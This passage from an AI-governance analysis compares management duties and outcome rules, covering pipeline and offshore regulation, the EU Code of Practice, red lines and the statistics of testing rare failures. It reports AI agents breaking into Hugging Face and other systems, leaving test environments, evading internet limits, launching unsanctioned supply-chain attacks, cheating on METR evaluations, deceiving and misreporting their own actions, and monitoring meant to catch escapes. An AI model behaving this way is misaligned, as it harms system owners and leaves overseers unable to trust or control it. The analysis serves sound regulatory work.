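Coglianese and Crum cite two studies in which management duties appear to have reduced harm. In the 1990s, 14 American states began requiring factories to review how they used toxic chemicals and to set their own goals and procedures for reducing the risk. In *Are management-based regulations effective?*, Bennear (2007) used data on just over 31,000 manufacturing plants to compare changes at plants under these rules with changes at other plants. The regulated plants made larger reductions in the pounds of toxic chemicals they released, and were more likely to prevent pollution at its source, for example by using less of a chemical.

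This comparison removes trends that affected every factory, but the states that adopted the rules may have differed from the others in ways that also reduced pollution. The data come from the Toxics Release Inventory, where a factory can appear cleaner just by dropping below a reporting threshold, so Bennear had good reason to examine how many chemicals each factory reported as well as how much it released.

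Voluntary state programmes to prevent pollution also seem to have worked, cutting a plant's annual releases by an estimated 11 to 15%. Part of the benefit of a planning duty may therefore come from getting managers to look at a problem they had ignored, rather than from the threat of a penalty.

The other study, by Minor and Parrett (2017), is about a federal rule for juice producers. Foodborne illness fell after the rule took effect. The rule requires producers to work out where contamination could occur, choose steps that control it, such as pasteurisation, and monitor those steps. It also requires a treatment that reduces the most resistant dangerous germ 100,000-fold. Because the rule combines a management duty with a specified outcome, the fall in illness can't show that the management duty would have been enough by itself.

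Pollution and food poisoning happen every year, so managers and researchers can see whether a plan to reduce them is working. Catastrophes are rarer and provide much less evidence. If a management duty halved the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 2% to 1%, the chance of getting through ten years without one would rise only from 82% to 90%. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore be very weak evidence that the duty had worked.

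### Pipelines and offshore oil

Pipelines and offshore drilling are a closer comparison because their worst accidents are rare and enormous. A National Academies committee that included Coglianese examined how regulators in four countries used management duties in these industries.

Since 2000, American regulators have required pipeline operators to run "integrity management" programmes, starting with large pipelines for oil and other hazardous liquids. Operators identify the threats to their pipelines, decide which to deal with first and measure the results. The regulator reasoned that many failures had several interacting causes, and that separate rules about valves and steel didn't cover the interactions. This reasoning resembles Leveson's account of accidents.

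In 2010, a gas pipeline exploded in San Bruno, California, killing eight people and damaging more than 100 homes. The Department of Transportation later commissioned an evaluation of the programmes. The evaluation, which reported in 2016, found no clear evidence of the expected safety gains, particularly for long-distance gas pipelines. It attributed the gains that had occurred to other rules, especially those meant to prevent damage by people digging near pipes. Those rules combine a specific measure, a phone number to call before digging, with a plan suited to each pipeline's surroundings. The committee didn't check the evaluation's statistics, which came with many caveats, so the finding gives reason to doubt the programmes but doesn't prove that they failed.

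Regulators told the committee, however, that many operators still assessed risk with crude methods and couldn't tell whether their own programmes worked. Inspectors also had trouble, because they were used to checking whether a valve was in place and now had to judge the quality of a plan. Federal staff had a 132-page manual for inspecting the largest pipeline systems, while state inspectors of local gas networks had an 11-page form for checking documents.

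Offshore operators in the United States have had to run similar management systems since the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010. At first they audited themselves. The regulator found that they cared more about documenting their systems than applying them, and tended to adopt a standard system instead of designing one for their own operations. Some people in the industry call this "pencil-whipping". The regulator now requires outside audits every three years, but it can't accredit the auditors, so a centre belonging to the industry's trade association does.

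Britain and Norway supervise their operators more closely. Before starting work, an operator must convince the regulator that its safety plan rests on rigorous analysis. British officials then spend days on a platform, talking to workers and checking whether they follow the plan. The two countries employ relatively large staffs to oversee fewer than 500 facilities, while the American regulator had about 120 inspectors for more than 2,000. The committee didn't try to determine which approach was safer.

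Coglianese and the rest of the committee reviewed the wider research and found that management duties seem to have reduced risk in some settings, but that the effect can fade. Once a company has fixed the easy problems, planning may turn into paperwork. Thresholds can also backfire. Some small chemical firms moved hazardous stock off site to stay below a planning rule's threshold, and some of it ended up in unsafe conditions.

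Frontier AI is easier to supervise than offshore oil in one respect. Only a few companies develop it, so an agency could afford to keep a team at each, much as Norway sends teams to operators' control rooms. Recruitment would be harder. Both American agencies struggled to hire engineers because private companies paid more, and the pay gap is probably larger in AI.

### How detailed should the duties be?

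Regulators in these industries have reached opposite conclusions about how detailed their requirements should be. The American pipeline agency keeps adding detail, while Britain and Norway keep their requirements general because they fear that too much instruction would make operators feel less responsible for safety.

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends that regulation of frontier AI start with principles, such as that frontier systems should be safe and secure. Regulators and third parties would closely oversee how developers applied these principles, and governments would urgently build their own expertise. Requirements would become more specific over time. Specific rules are easier to enforce and give companies more certainty, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking.

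This recommendation rests on seven assumptions, and Schuett and colleagues accept that someone who disputes them might prefer more rules from the start. The right-hand column gives an assessment of each one for late 2026.

| Assumption | Does it still hold? |
|---|---|
| A. People understand the risks poorly, and the risks change quickly | Yes, though less so for biological misuse and cyberattacks |
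| B. Many safety practices are still new | Partly. Safety frameworks are common, but the monitoring of agents is immature |
| C. Developers are best placed to improve safety practices | Mostly, because outsiders seldom have the same access to models |
| D. Developers' incentives conflict with the public interest | Yes, and many of their own employees describe pressure not to slow down alone |
| E. Regulators have little expertise or information | Less than before, since new laws give them reports and powers to ask questions |
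| F. Regulators are better at judging companies' practices than at writing detailed rules | Only if they have skilled staff |
| G. Developers can cope with uncertain rules | Yes for the largest companies |

Assumption F matters most, but the evidence from pipelines counts against it, because inspectors found it harder to judge a management plan than to enforce a detailed rule. F is also in some tension with E, because an agency that knows too little to write a good rule may also fail to recognise a bad plan.

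An official who reads several developers' plans can compare them. If four companies monitor their agents in real time and a fifth reviews the records weeks later, the official can ask the fifth why it is behind without knowing what the ideal system is. This would work for an agency with good staff and access to every developer's plans, but not for one with only an 11-page form.

Assumption D supports close oversight more than it supports principles, because a developer can choose the least demanding reading of a vague principle and has a reason to do so when under competitive pressure. Assumption G is safer. Small gas utilities preferred detailed rules because they had few engineers to write plans, while large pipeline companies wanted flexibility, and frontier developers are more like the large companies.

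Where A and B have weakened, governments should now adopt the more specific rules that Schuett and colleagues expected. After the incidents of 2026, for example, a government doesn't need more research before it requires developers to monitor agents while they work.

### The European duties

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has imposed broad duties on developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. They must evaluate these models, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable.

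A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives more detail. Signing it is voluntary, but companies that sign can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign.

Under that chapter, a developer writes a safety framework and examines each model for four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
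- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people
- loss of human control over the model

The developer also has to look for other systemic risks. It decides in advance what level of each risk it would accept, explains why, and may not go ahead with a model that exceeds that level. It sends the European Commission's AI Office a report on the model and usually has to involve independent evaluators. There are exceptions, such as when a model is similar to one the developer has already shown to be safe.

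The code therefore combines a management duty with a specified outcome, but the company chooses the outcome. Two developers could each meet their own standard while accepting quite different chances that their models will help a terrorist. Much depends on whether the Commission is willing to say that a company's standard is too low.

Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also require a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model's sale, or have the model withdrawn. The fines described earlier for misleading answers also apply to breaches of the duties themselves. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

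American states rely more on what companies write about themselves, such as the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires. Illinois' SB 315 provides for audits from 2028. How much these audits add will depend on what the auditors are allowed to examine.

### If-then commitments under competition

Many safety frameworks contain if-then commitments. These suit a technology that nobody can forecast well, because the developer doesn't have to predict when a model will be able to help design a pathogen. It only has to keep testing for that ability and have the safeguards ready. The most expensive precautions can wait until they are needed.

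Anthropic published an early example, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy defined levels of safeguards, loosely based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs, and required higher levels for more dangerous models. Anthropic pledged that if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, it would pause training until the safeguards caught up. Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped that pledge.

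Such a pledge is hard to keep. Suppose five developers are close to the same dangerous capability, and each has an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe if it goes ahead without proper safeguards.

| Who pauses | Chance of a catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 4.9% |
| One developer | 3.9% |
| All five | 0% |

A developer that pauses alone loses sales, and perhaps staff, to reduce the risk by about one percentage point. If its customers move to a less careful rival, the risk may not fall at all. A pledge to pause costs almost nothing while the capability is years away, but it becomes expensive when it is supposed to take effect.

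A company can also change the commitments it sets for itself, and SB 53 requires it to follow only the current version of its framework.

Dropping the pledge is defensible. If only the more careful companies stop, the careless ones will build the most capable models. A promise that the company doesn't expect to keep also misleads anyone who relies on it. Anthropic still slows down sometimes, as when it delayed its next training run in November 2026. But it chose that delay and its length, and a government can't base its safety policy on a choice that the company may not make next time.

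A law could keep the if-then structure but stop developers from rewriting it. The legislature would name the capability and the precaution, so every developer under the law would have to take the same precaution at the same point. Developers abroad might still go ahead without it. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a company can avoid triggering a precaution by not testing for the capability. A duty to manage risk would help with this problem within the country. If the law also required the tests, failing to run them would itself be a breach.

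### Can an audit test more than paperwork?

A company can write an excellent plan and ignore it, as the offshore regulator discovered. Coglianese and Crum accept that companies may "go through the motions" unless someone audits them. An auditor who just reads the documents will miss this, but auditors can also test whether the procedures work.

Suppose a developer claims in its plan that its monitoring catches 90% of agents' attempts to leave a test environment. An auditor could test this by simulating 20 attempts without warning the monitoring team. If the claim were true, the team would catch 12 or fewer in only about one in 2,400 such audits. A result that bad would be strong evidence against the claim, even if the plan had seemed sound.

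An auditor can test other parts of a plan in similar ways. They could repeat an evaluation for dangerous capabilities and try harder than the developer did to bring them out. They could also pick a risk that the developer recorded six months earlier and trace what its engineers did about it, or interview staff without their managers present.

Audits of this kind are slow. Canada's pipeline regulator can take nearly a year to audit one operator's management systems, and a frontier developer might release several models in that time. Auditors would probably need permanent access, as the outside evaluators would have under Amodei's plan.

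A duty to manage risk should require companies' plans to contain claims that an outsider can check. If a plan promises only "appropriate monitoring", hardly any result would count as a failure, so a company might be safer from penalties with a vague plan than with a precise one. OpenAI was able to dispute the Midas Project's accusation partly because OpenAI's framework could be read in more than one way.

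Even after a successful audit, somebody has to decide whether catching 90% of attempts is good enough. If agents made 1,000 attempts in a year, the monitors would miss about 100.

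## Stating safety as a required outcome

A legislature could itself set a legal limit on the number of escapes, which would specify an outcome as well as a procedure. Outcome rules for AI take four forms.

| Form | What the rule fixes | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden behaviour | Something a system must not do | No system may break into a computer without permission |
| Ceiling on the probability of harm | The highest acceptable chance of a stated harm | The yearly chance that a model causes a cyberattack costing over $1 billion must stay below 1 in 10,000 (invented figures) |
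| Limit on capability | What a system is able to do | Nobody may build a system that could carry out a serious cyberattack by itself |
| Comparison with existing risk | How much danger a system adds | Hadfield's rule that a model must not improve a terrorist's chance of making a bioweapon |

### What a system does and what it could do

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and eight colleagues list possible "red lines" for AI behaviour in the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025). One is that AI systems must not break into computer systems. Chinese and Western scientists had gone further in Beijing a year earlier. According to DailyAI's *Western, Chinese scientists draw AI development 'red lines'* (2024), they wanted AI systems to be incapable of carrying out, by themselves, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses.

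The difference matters for models that already exist. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI said in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra, with the right tools and access, could find new security flaws and work out how to attack secure systems without human help. Having these abilities probably puts the model over the Beijing line, whereas a rule about behaviour would let it stay on the market as long as it attacked nobody.

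A capability limit protects people even if someone steals the model's weights and trains away its refusals. But it takes a useful tool from the people who find and fix security flaws. A limit on behaviour takes less away from them, but it is enough only if the developer can keep control of the model and predict what it will do.

The most ambitious capability limit is in the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, published in October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing AI that would far outperform all humans at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until the public strongly supported building such AI and scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely.

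Nobody can test a system for superintelligence before building it, so a government would have to enforce this limit indirectly. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes to do so mostly through conditions. Member countries would restrict research that contributes to frontier AI, and inspectors would check that medium-sized training runs used only approved methods.

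### Ceilings in aviation and nuclear power

Other industries set numerical limits on risk. Under American aviation guidance, failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour. At exactly that rate, a fleet that flew 50 million hours a year would have one such failure every 20 years on average.

British nuclear regulation sets two thresholds for the risk of death to a member of the public, according to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024). A risk above 1 in 10,000 per year of a plant's operation is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable". Between the two, the operator has to make the risk as low as reasonably practicable, which typically means adding safeguards until the cost of another one would be grossly disproportionate to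 its benefit. An operator might therefore have to spend $15 million to prevent $10 million of expected harm, which an ordinary cost-benefit test would not require.

A ceiling also has to reflect how bad the harm would be. A 1 in 100 million chance of killing a billion people has the same expected death toll as ten certain deaths, but few people would find them equally acceptable. So regulators often set a different maximum likelihood for each of several levels of severity. For example, they could accept accidents that kill 10 people once in 1,000 years, but accidents that kill 10,000 only once in 10 million years.

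Even an absolute ban on some behaviour implies a ceiling on its probability if developers have to show in advance that they will comply. Suppose a company's agents carry out a billion tasks a year and each task has a one in a billion chance of leading to a break-in. The chance of at least one break-in is 63%. To reduce that to 1%, the company would have to cut the chance per task to about one in 100 billion. A regulator who approves models beforehand therefore has to decide what chance of a break-in is acceptable, whereas a court that punishes break-ins afterwards can treat the ban as absolute.

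### From an acceptable risk to a capability threshold

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung recommend that AI companies first set a threshold for acceptable risk, then model how their systems could lead to harm, and then work out which capabilities would push the risk over that threshold. In practice, companies would rely mainly on these capability thresholds, because capabilities are easier to test for than risks.

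For the biorisk outcome, a very simple model of the risk that a model adds each year is

added risk ≈ *n* × *a* × (*p*₁ − *p*₀).

- *n* is the number of groups that try to make a bioweapon in a year.
- *a* is the share of those groups that can get help from the model.
- *p*₁ − *p*₀ is how much that help raises a group's chance of success.

Suppose the government accepts an added risk of at most 1 in 10,000 a year. In the earlier invented example, a model raised a group's chance of success from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000, so *p*₁ − *p*₀ is 0.002.

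| Groups that try each year | Share that can get help | Added risk per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 2 | 20 in 10,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 40 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 20 | 1 in 40 | 10 in 10,000 |

If there are two groups, the developer can meet the risk ceiling by screening its customers, without changing the model, but if there are 20, the same screening leaves the risk ten times too high. Nobody outside the intelligence services has a good estimate of the number of groups, and even the services' estimate may be poor. A developer that wants to release its model has a reason to assume a low number.

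Koessler and colleagues recognise this incentive to produce low estimates, and they consider current estimates of AI risk highly unreliable. They therefore want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them. A government could weaken the incentive by setting the number of groups itself and leaving the developer to estimate only what its own model and safeguards do.

Despite these problems, a risk threshold set in advance makes it harder for a company to decide after the tests that whatever risk it found is acceptable. Risk thresholds for cyberattacks and bioweapons can also be set in the same unit, such as expected deaths, so that a company doesn't spend heavily on one danger while neglecting a larger one. A company that considers only whether a capability could lead to disaster, and not how likely that is, may set its capability thresholds too low.

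Europe's Code of Practice, published a year later, also relies mainly on capabilities. Developers that sign it must define risk levels by what a model can do, and may add estimates of the risk itself.

### Why a government might specify the result

A developer can meet every condition and the harm can still occur. The break-in at Hugging Face happened while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, which a duty to manage risk would require a developer to find out. The test was reasonable in itself, but it led to the harm that such tests exist to prevent. An outcome rule would at least make clear that running the test was not enough.

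A government also has a better claim than a company to decide how much risk the public should bear. When a company releases a frontier model, it accepts some chance of disaster on behalf of people who may never have heard of the company. Engineers can estimate that chance, but they have no special authority to decide whether it is worth taking. Koessler and colleagues call regulators the most legitimate actors to make this judgment, and point out that a regulator can consult the public first, as the American nuclear regulator has done.

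The third argument concerns the burden of proof. In the *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023) for a US Senate forum, Russell argued that developers should have to show regulators that their systems are safe before releasing them, as makers of aircraft, medicines and nuclear plants do. He conceded that "safe" is too vague a requirement. According to Gu (2025), in *Behavioral red lines highlighted for AI safety*, he later told reporters that general-purpose AI can go wrong in too many ways for anyone to list. But people can list some things a system definitely must not do, such as copy itself, break into other computers or reveal classified information. The developer would have to prove that its system won't do any of these.

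Russell calls such rules necessary but not sufficient for safe AI, and he values them partly for their effect on research. A developer that has to prove what its model won't do needs to understand the model much better than developers do now. The rules would therefore be technology-forcing, like the American limits on car emissions. For the same reason, he and his colleagues want red lines that a company can't satisfy with a simple output filter.

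How strict Russell's rule would be depends almost entirely on what counts as proof. He describes the inner workings of large models as mostly impossible to understand, so if regulators demanded a mathematical proof, probably no current frontier model could pass, and the rule would amount to a moratorium. Russell may not mind this, since he thinks moving closer to human-level AI at the current level of safety is an unacceptable risk. But he and his colleagues also mention safety cases as a way to comply. Under that weaker standard, some models would pass, and the regulator would have to judge whether each developer's argument was good enough.

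His treatment of published weights is less practical. He would require any system that crossed a red line to leave the market at once, and every copy of an open model to register itself and contain code that lets a regulator shut it down. But anyone who has the weights can run them with software that lacks this code. Enforcing the requirement would probably mean banning the publication of weights for any model it covered.

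### The campaign for international red lines

In September 2025, signatories of the Global Call for AI Red Lines urged governments to agree on international red lines, with strong enforcement, by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have now signed, including Russell, Hadfield, Acemoglu and OpenAI's Pachocki. The campaign suggests a treaty, national regulators that license advanced systems, and an international body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to verify compliance.

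The campaign gives examples of red lines but doesn't endorse any in particular. Its organisers report that the same six subjects came up at all their workshops: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, offensive hacking, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and the safety of children. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence of agreement, because people who attend such workshops mostly favour red lines already. It is also much easier to agree that loss of control is unacceptable than to agree on which events count as loss of control.

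Existing prohibitions mostly concern how people use AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds this pattern in countries outside the two AI superpowers. About half of their bans on particular uses are in binding law, and about half specify some way to detect a breach. Even the United States and China have agreed on one such limit, that humans rather than AI should control the use of nuclear weapons. A ban on a use is easier to write because it regulates people, whom existing law can already punish, but it doesn't cover an AI agent that does something nobody asked for.

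### Four tests for an outcome rule

An outcome rule can do its job if it meets four tests:

1. People can state the outcome without serious dispute about what would breach it.
2. Somebody can observe a breach.
3. Somebody can attribute the breach to a particular developer.
4. The government can enforce the rule before the harm becomes irreversible.

Russell and his colleagues say a good red line should be clear, concern something obviously unacceptable, and apply everywhere. The first criterion largely overlaps with the need for a rule that people can state and observe, but a red line could meet all three and still be impossible to enforce in time.

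| Test | Biorisk outcome | No unauthorised access to outside systems |
|---|---|---|
| Stated without dispute | Partly | Mostly |
| Observed | Only indirectly | Yes, but often late |
| Attributed to a developer | Easily before release, with difficulty after an attack | Usually, if developers keep and check their records |
| Enforced before irreversible harm | Only if the rule applies before release | Usually, because most intrusions do limited damage |

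Russell and his colleagues admit that a ban on advising people about weapons of mass destruction is hard to define, because the same page of laboratory tips can be useless to a virologist and valuable to a beginner. Hadfield's version of the biorisk outcome avoids having to define "advice", since it compares only the chances of success. But the law would still have to specify whose chances count, because a model might help beginners a great deal and trained biologists hardly at all.

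The rule has to apply before release. After an attack, it would be too late to prevent the harm, and investigators would face the same problems of proof as victims who sue. Attribution is easy while a model is still with its developer, but the only evidence about the outcome is then indirect. A regulator would have to infer a terrorist group's chance of success from evaluations, with all their weaknesses.

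A rule against unauthorised access does better, mainly because computer-crime law already defines the outcome and intrusions leave traces. Some disputes would remain. Mondaq's *AI Gone Rogue* (2026) describes how Anthropic's models got into three organisations' systems during tests in July 2026 or earlier. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, so they may have treated real systems as part of the exercise. Such a mistake might matter in a criminal case, but an outcome rule can depend only on whether the owner had given permission.

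The weaker point is that breaches may go unnoticed. Hugging Face noticed its own intruders, but two of the three organisations in Anthropic's case had not. Anthropic found those incidents by reviewing its test records after OpenAI's disclosure. Identifying who was responsible also depended on the developers. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI did not confirm until days later that its models were responsible. A rule against unauthorised access therefore works much better if developers also have to keep records of what their agents do and review those records quickly.

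The damage from most intrusions can be repaired, though stolen data can't be recovered. A government can usually punish the developer for one intrusion and expect it to prevent the next. But an intrusion into a hospital or a power grid could kill people immediately, so for those systems the rule would need to prevent the first intrusion too.

### An outcome that was already illegal

Unauthorised access was already illegal when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The models were running with reduced safeguards and, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure as well as outside systems. The main cause was a research model that OpenAI had never released.

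The prohibition failed partly because it was written for people. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended the access. Mondaq's article suggests that a recklessness provision might apply to a company that turned off safeguards while leaving a connection to the outside world. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that existing law may not give a clear answer.

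A lawsuit may settle part of the question. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit, sued OpenAI on 29 September under California's computer-crime law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The suit relies on the California statute that stops defendants from arguing that their AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". The nonprofit also wants the court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). If the court agreed, it would in effect impose a specified outcome on one company.

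Even a clear law would have applied only after the break-in, although there was time to act earlier. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the behaviour first appeared more than two months before the incident. OpenAI missed several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). An outcome rule could therefore cover an earlier step, such as a model leaving its test environment without permission. If that had been a violation that the developer had to report, regulators could have stepped in before any outside company was harmed.

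Russell's version of the rule wouldn't have helped, because it requires proof before release and this model was still inside the company. Extending the rule to unreleased models is difficult because a developer can't show how a model behaves without testing it, and in this case the harm came from a test. The developer therefore has to isolate the model securely before it has much evidence about how the model behaves. Secure isolation is a condition, but inspectors can judge it against the forbidden outcome by checking whether anything gets out.

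Detection has since become faster in at least one case. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training got around its internet restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. Mint reports that monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. The response was still slow compared with how fast agents can act. The models that attacked Hugging Face took about 17,000 actions in under two days, or roughly 900 every two and a half hours.

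### The model that OpenAI held back

A few days later, OpenAI applied something like an outcome rule to itself. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved the model after internal tests. In *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, Rai (2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

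The decision does well on two of the four tests, since the model was clearly OpenAI's and the company acted before any customer could use it. OpenAI could also observe the failures, though outsiders have only its account of them. But the company hasn't stated the outcome in a form that anyone else could apply, because it hasn't said how much deception is too much. If a later version passes, the public won't know whether the model improved or the standard changed.

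A public standard could, for example, require that a new model not take unauthorised actions more often than the one it replaces. Such a rule would be demanding. According to Mint, the UK AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released despite the finding, was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. Judged by those simulations alone, the rule would have blocked the release. The rule would also have a weakness that Hadfield's non-AI baseline avoids, since a company whose old model behaved badly would face a lower standard for the new one.

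GPT-6.1 Astra's failures were connected to an improvement in its persistence. Jain said that the model had become less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up when a task got difficult, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against the risk of unsafe or unauthorised behaviour. Customers notice when a model gives up and can switch to a competitor, but they are less likely to notice when it exceeds its permissions, especially if the damage falls on someone else. A law could therefore leave persistence to the market and limit only unauthorised actions.

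## Checking whether a required outcome is met

A limit on unauthorised actions is only as effective as the check used to enforce it. Rare failures are the hardest to check for, because a model can pass thousands of tests and still fail more often than the law allows.

### How many clean tests are enough

Suppose a law allows an agent to break into an outside system at most once in a million tasks. The developer gives the agent *n* test tasks and sees no break-ins. If the true failure rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that the developer can't rule out with 95% confidence. For small *p*, the answer is

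*p* ≈ 3/*n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 clean tests, the developer can claim a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. To claim a rate below one in a million, it needs three million clean tests, or more if some tests fail.

| Failures during testing | Tests needed to show a rate below one in a million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 million |
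| 1 | 4.7 million |
| 2 | 6.3 million |

A model that only just meets the limit would probably not pass. If its true failure rate is exactly one in a million, it has a 5% chance of completing three million tests without a failure. For a 95% chance, it would need a failure rate of about one in 58 million. A developer could also keep submitting slightly different versions until one passed. If 14 versions are tested independently and all are exactly at the limit, there is about a 51% chance that at least one passes, so a regulator has to know about the failed attempts.

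Long tests make this very expensive. In a recent hacking test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a median run of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours and cost $168, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Three million runs at that price would cost about $500 million. The company in the earlier example, whose agents carry out a billion tasks a year, needed a failure rate of about one in 100 billion per task to keep its yearly chance of a break-in to 1%. Demonstrating that rate would take 300 billion tests without a failure, which is as many tasks as the company's agents carry out in 300 years.

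Aviation has the same problem with its limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours. Three billion hours of testing would take a single aircraft about 340,000 years. Ricky Butler and George Finelli, two NASA researchers, argued in 1993 that testing could not establish such a low failure rate for software. Aircraft makers instead calculate the risk from the failure rates of individual parts and the number of backups. For software, regulators mainly check that the developers followed a demanding process, so even one of the best-known outcome limits relies partly on a condition.

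### Attackers and new uses

The rule of three assumes that the tests are independent and resemble the situations the model will meet in use. Suppose a developer writes 1,000 requests and rewords each one 3,000 times, making three million tests. If the model treats every version of a request the same way, these amount to only 1,000 independent tests, and the highest plausible failure rate is 3 in 1,000 rather than 1 in a million.

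The assumption is even less accurate for attackers, because they look for requests that make a model fail. A model that gives dangerous help in response to one request in 100 million has a 97% chance of passing three million random tests, but an attacker who finds wording that works can reuse and share it. For deliberate misuse, it is more useful to know how much skill and time an attacker needs to find a failure than how often random requests cause one. Testers can estimate this by paying experts to attack the model, but the estimate becomes outdated when somebody finds a better method.

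Ordinary use also changes. A customer may connect a model to a payment system that the developer never tested, or run a thousand copies on one task. An update changes the model too, so the developer can't simply combine the tests the old version passed with the new version's results. Records from real use can fill some of these gaps, and a company whose agents carry out a billion tasks a year will see many failures that are too rare for a laboratory to find. These records are useful for learning about small accidents, but not about catastrophes.

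### What current tests can measure

Tests of what models can do have become harder to interpret. METR (2026), a nonprofit research group, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored the cheating.

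| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Too long for the tasks to measure reliably |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. If a law banned models with a time horizon above 40 hours, whether GPT-5.6 Sol was legal would depend on how cheating was scored. Counting cheating as failure makes sense for measuring how well a model writes software, but it could understate the danger, since finding a way around a test's restrictions is a skill that matters for safety.

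Showing that a model can do something is also much easier than showing that it can't. AISI spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. Unlike in its earlier tests, AISI left no deliberate way in. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AISI, 2026) describes the setup. With its safeguards against cyberattacks switched off, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. This shows, with 95% confidence, that the model succeeds at least 78% of the time, but AISI stressed that its results showed only the minimum the model could do. If the model had failed every time, AISI would not have known whether it could have succeeded with better tools or instructions.

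AISI has also measured something close to a forbidden outcome. It gave models a hacking exercise and recorded whether they attacked targets outside the exercise by putting malicious code into software that other people use, which is called a supply-chain attack. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that other AI models simulated the whole environment, so nobody was at risk. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. A result of zero doesn't rule out such attacks. If GPT-5.5's result came from 50 runs, for example, its true rate could be almost 6%.

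GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A legal standard would have to specify whether such a reply counts as permission. When AISI rewrote the instructions to make clear that only listed, local parts of the environment were in scope, the model still occasionally completed an attack.

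OpenAI's own tests ranked the two newer models in the opposite order. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, which describes the model's abilities and risks, OpenAI reported that Astra stayed within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol did. In a simulation based on OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* gives the numbers.

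| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's simulated coding tasks, serious flags | 34 in 54,218 tasks | 73 in 54,218 tasks |
| AISI's simulated hacking exercise, completed attacks | 29.2% of runs | 6.3% of runs |

Both results could be right, because the first test covers a company's everyday work, while AISI designed the second to resemble incidents in which models had already misbehaved. If a law required each new model to take no more unauthorised actions than the last, GPT-6 Astra would have passed on OpenAI's test and failed on AISI's. Legislators would have to specify the situations to be tested as well as the behaviour, and preferably include some in which misbehaviour is likely.

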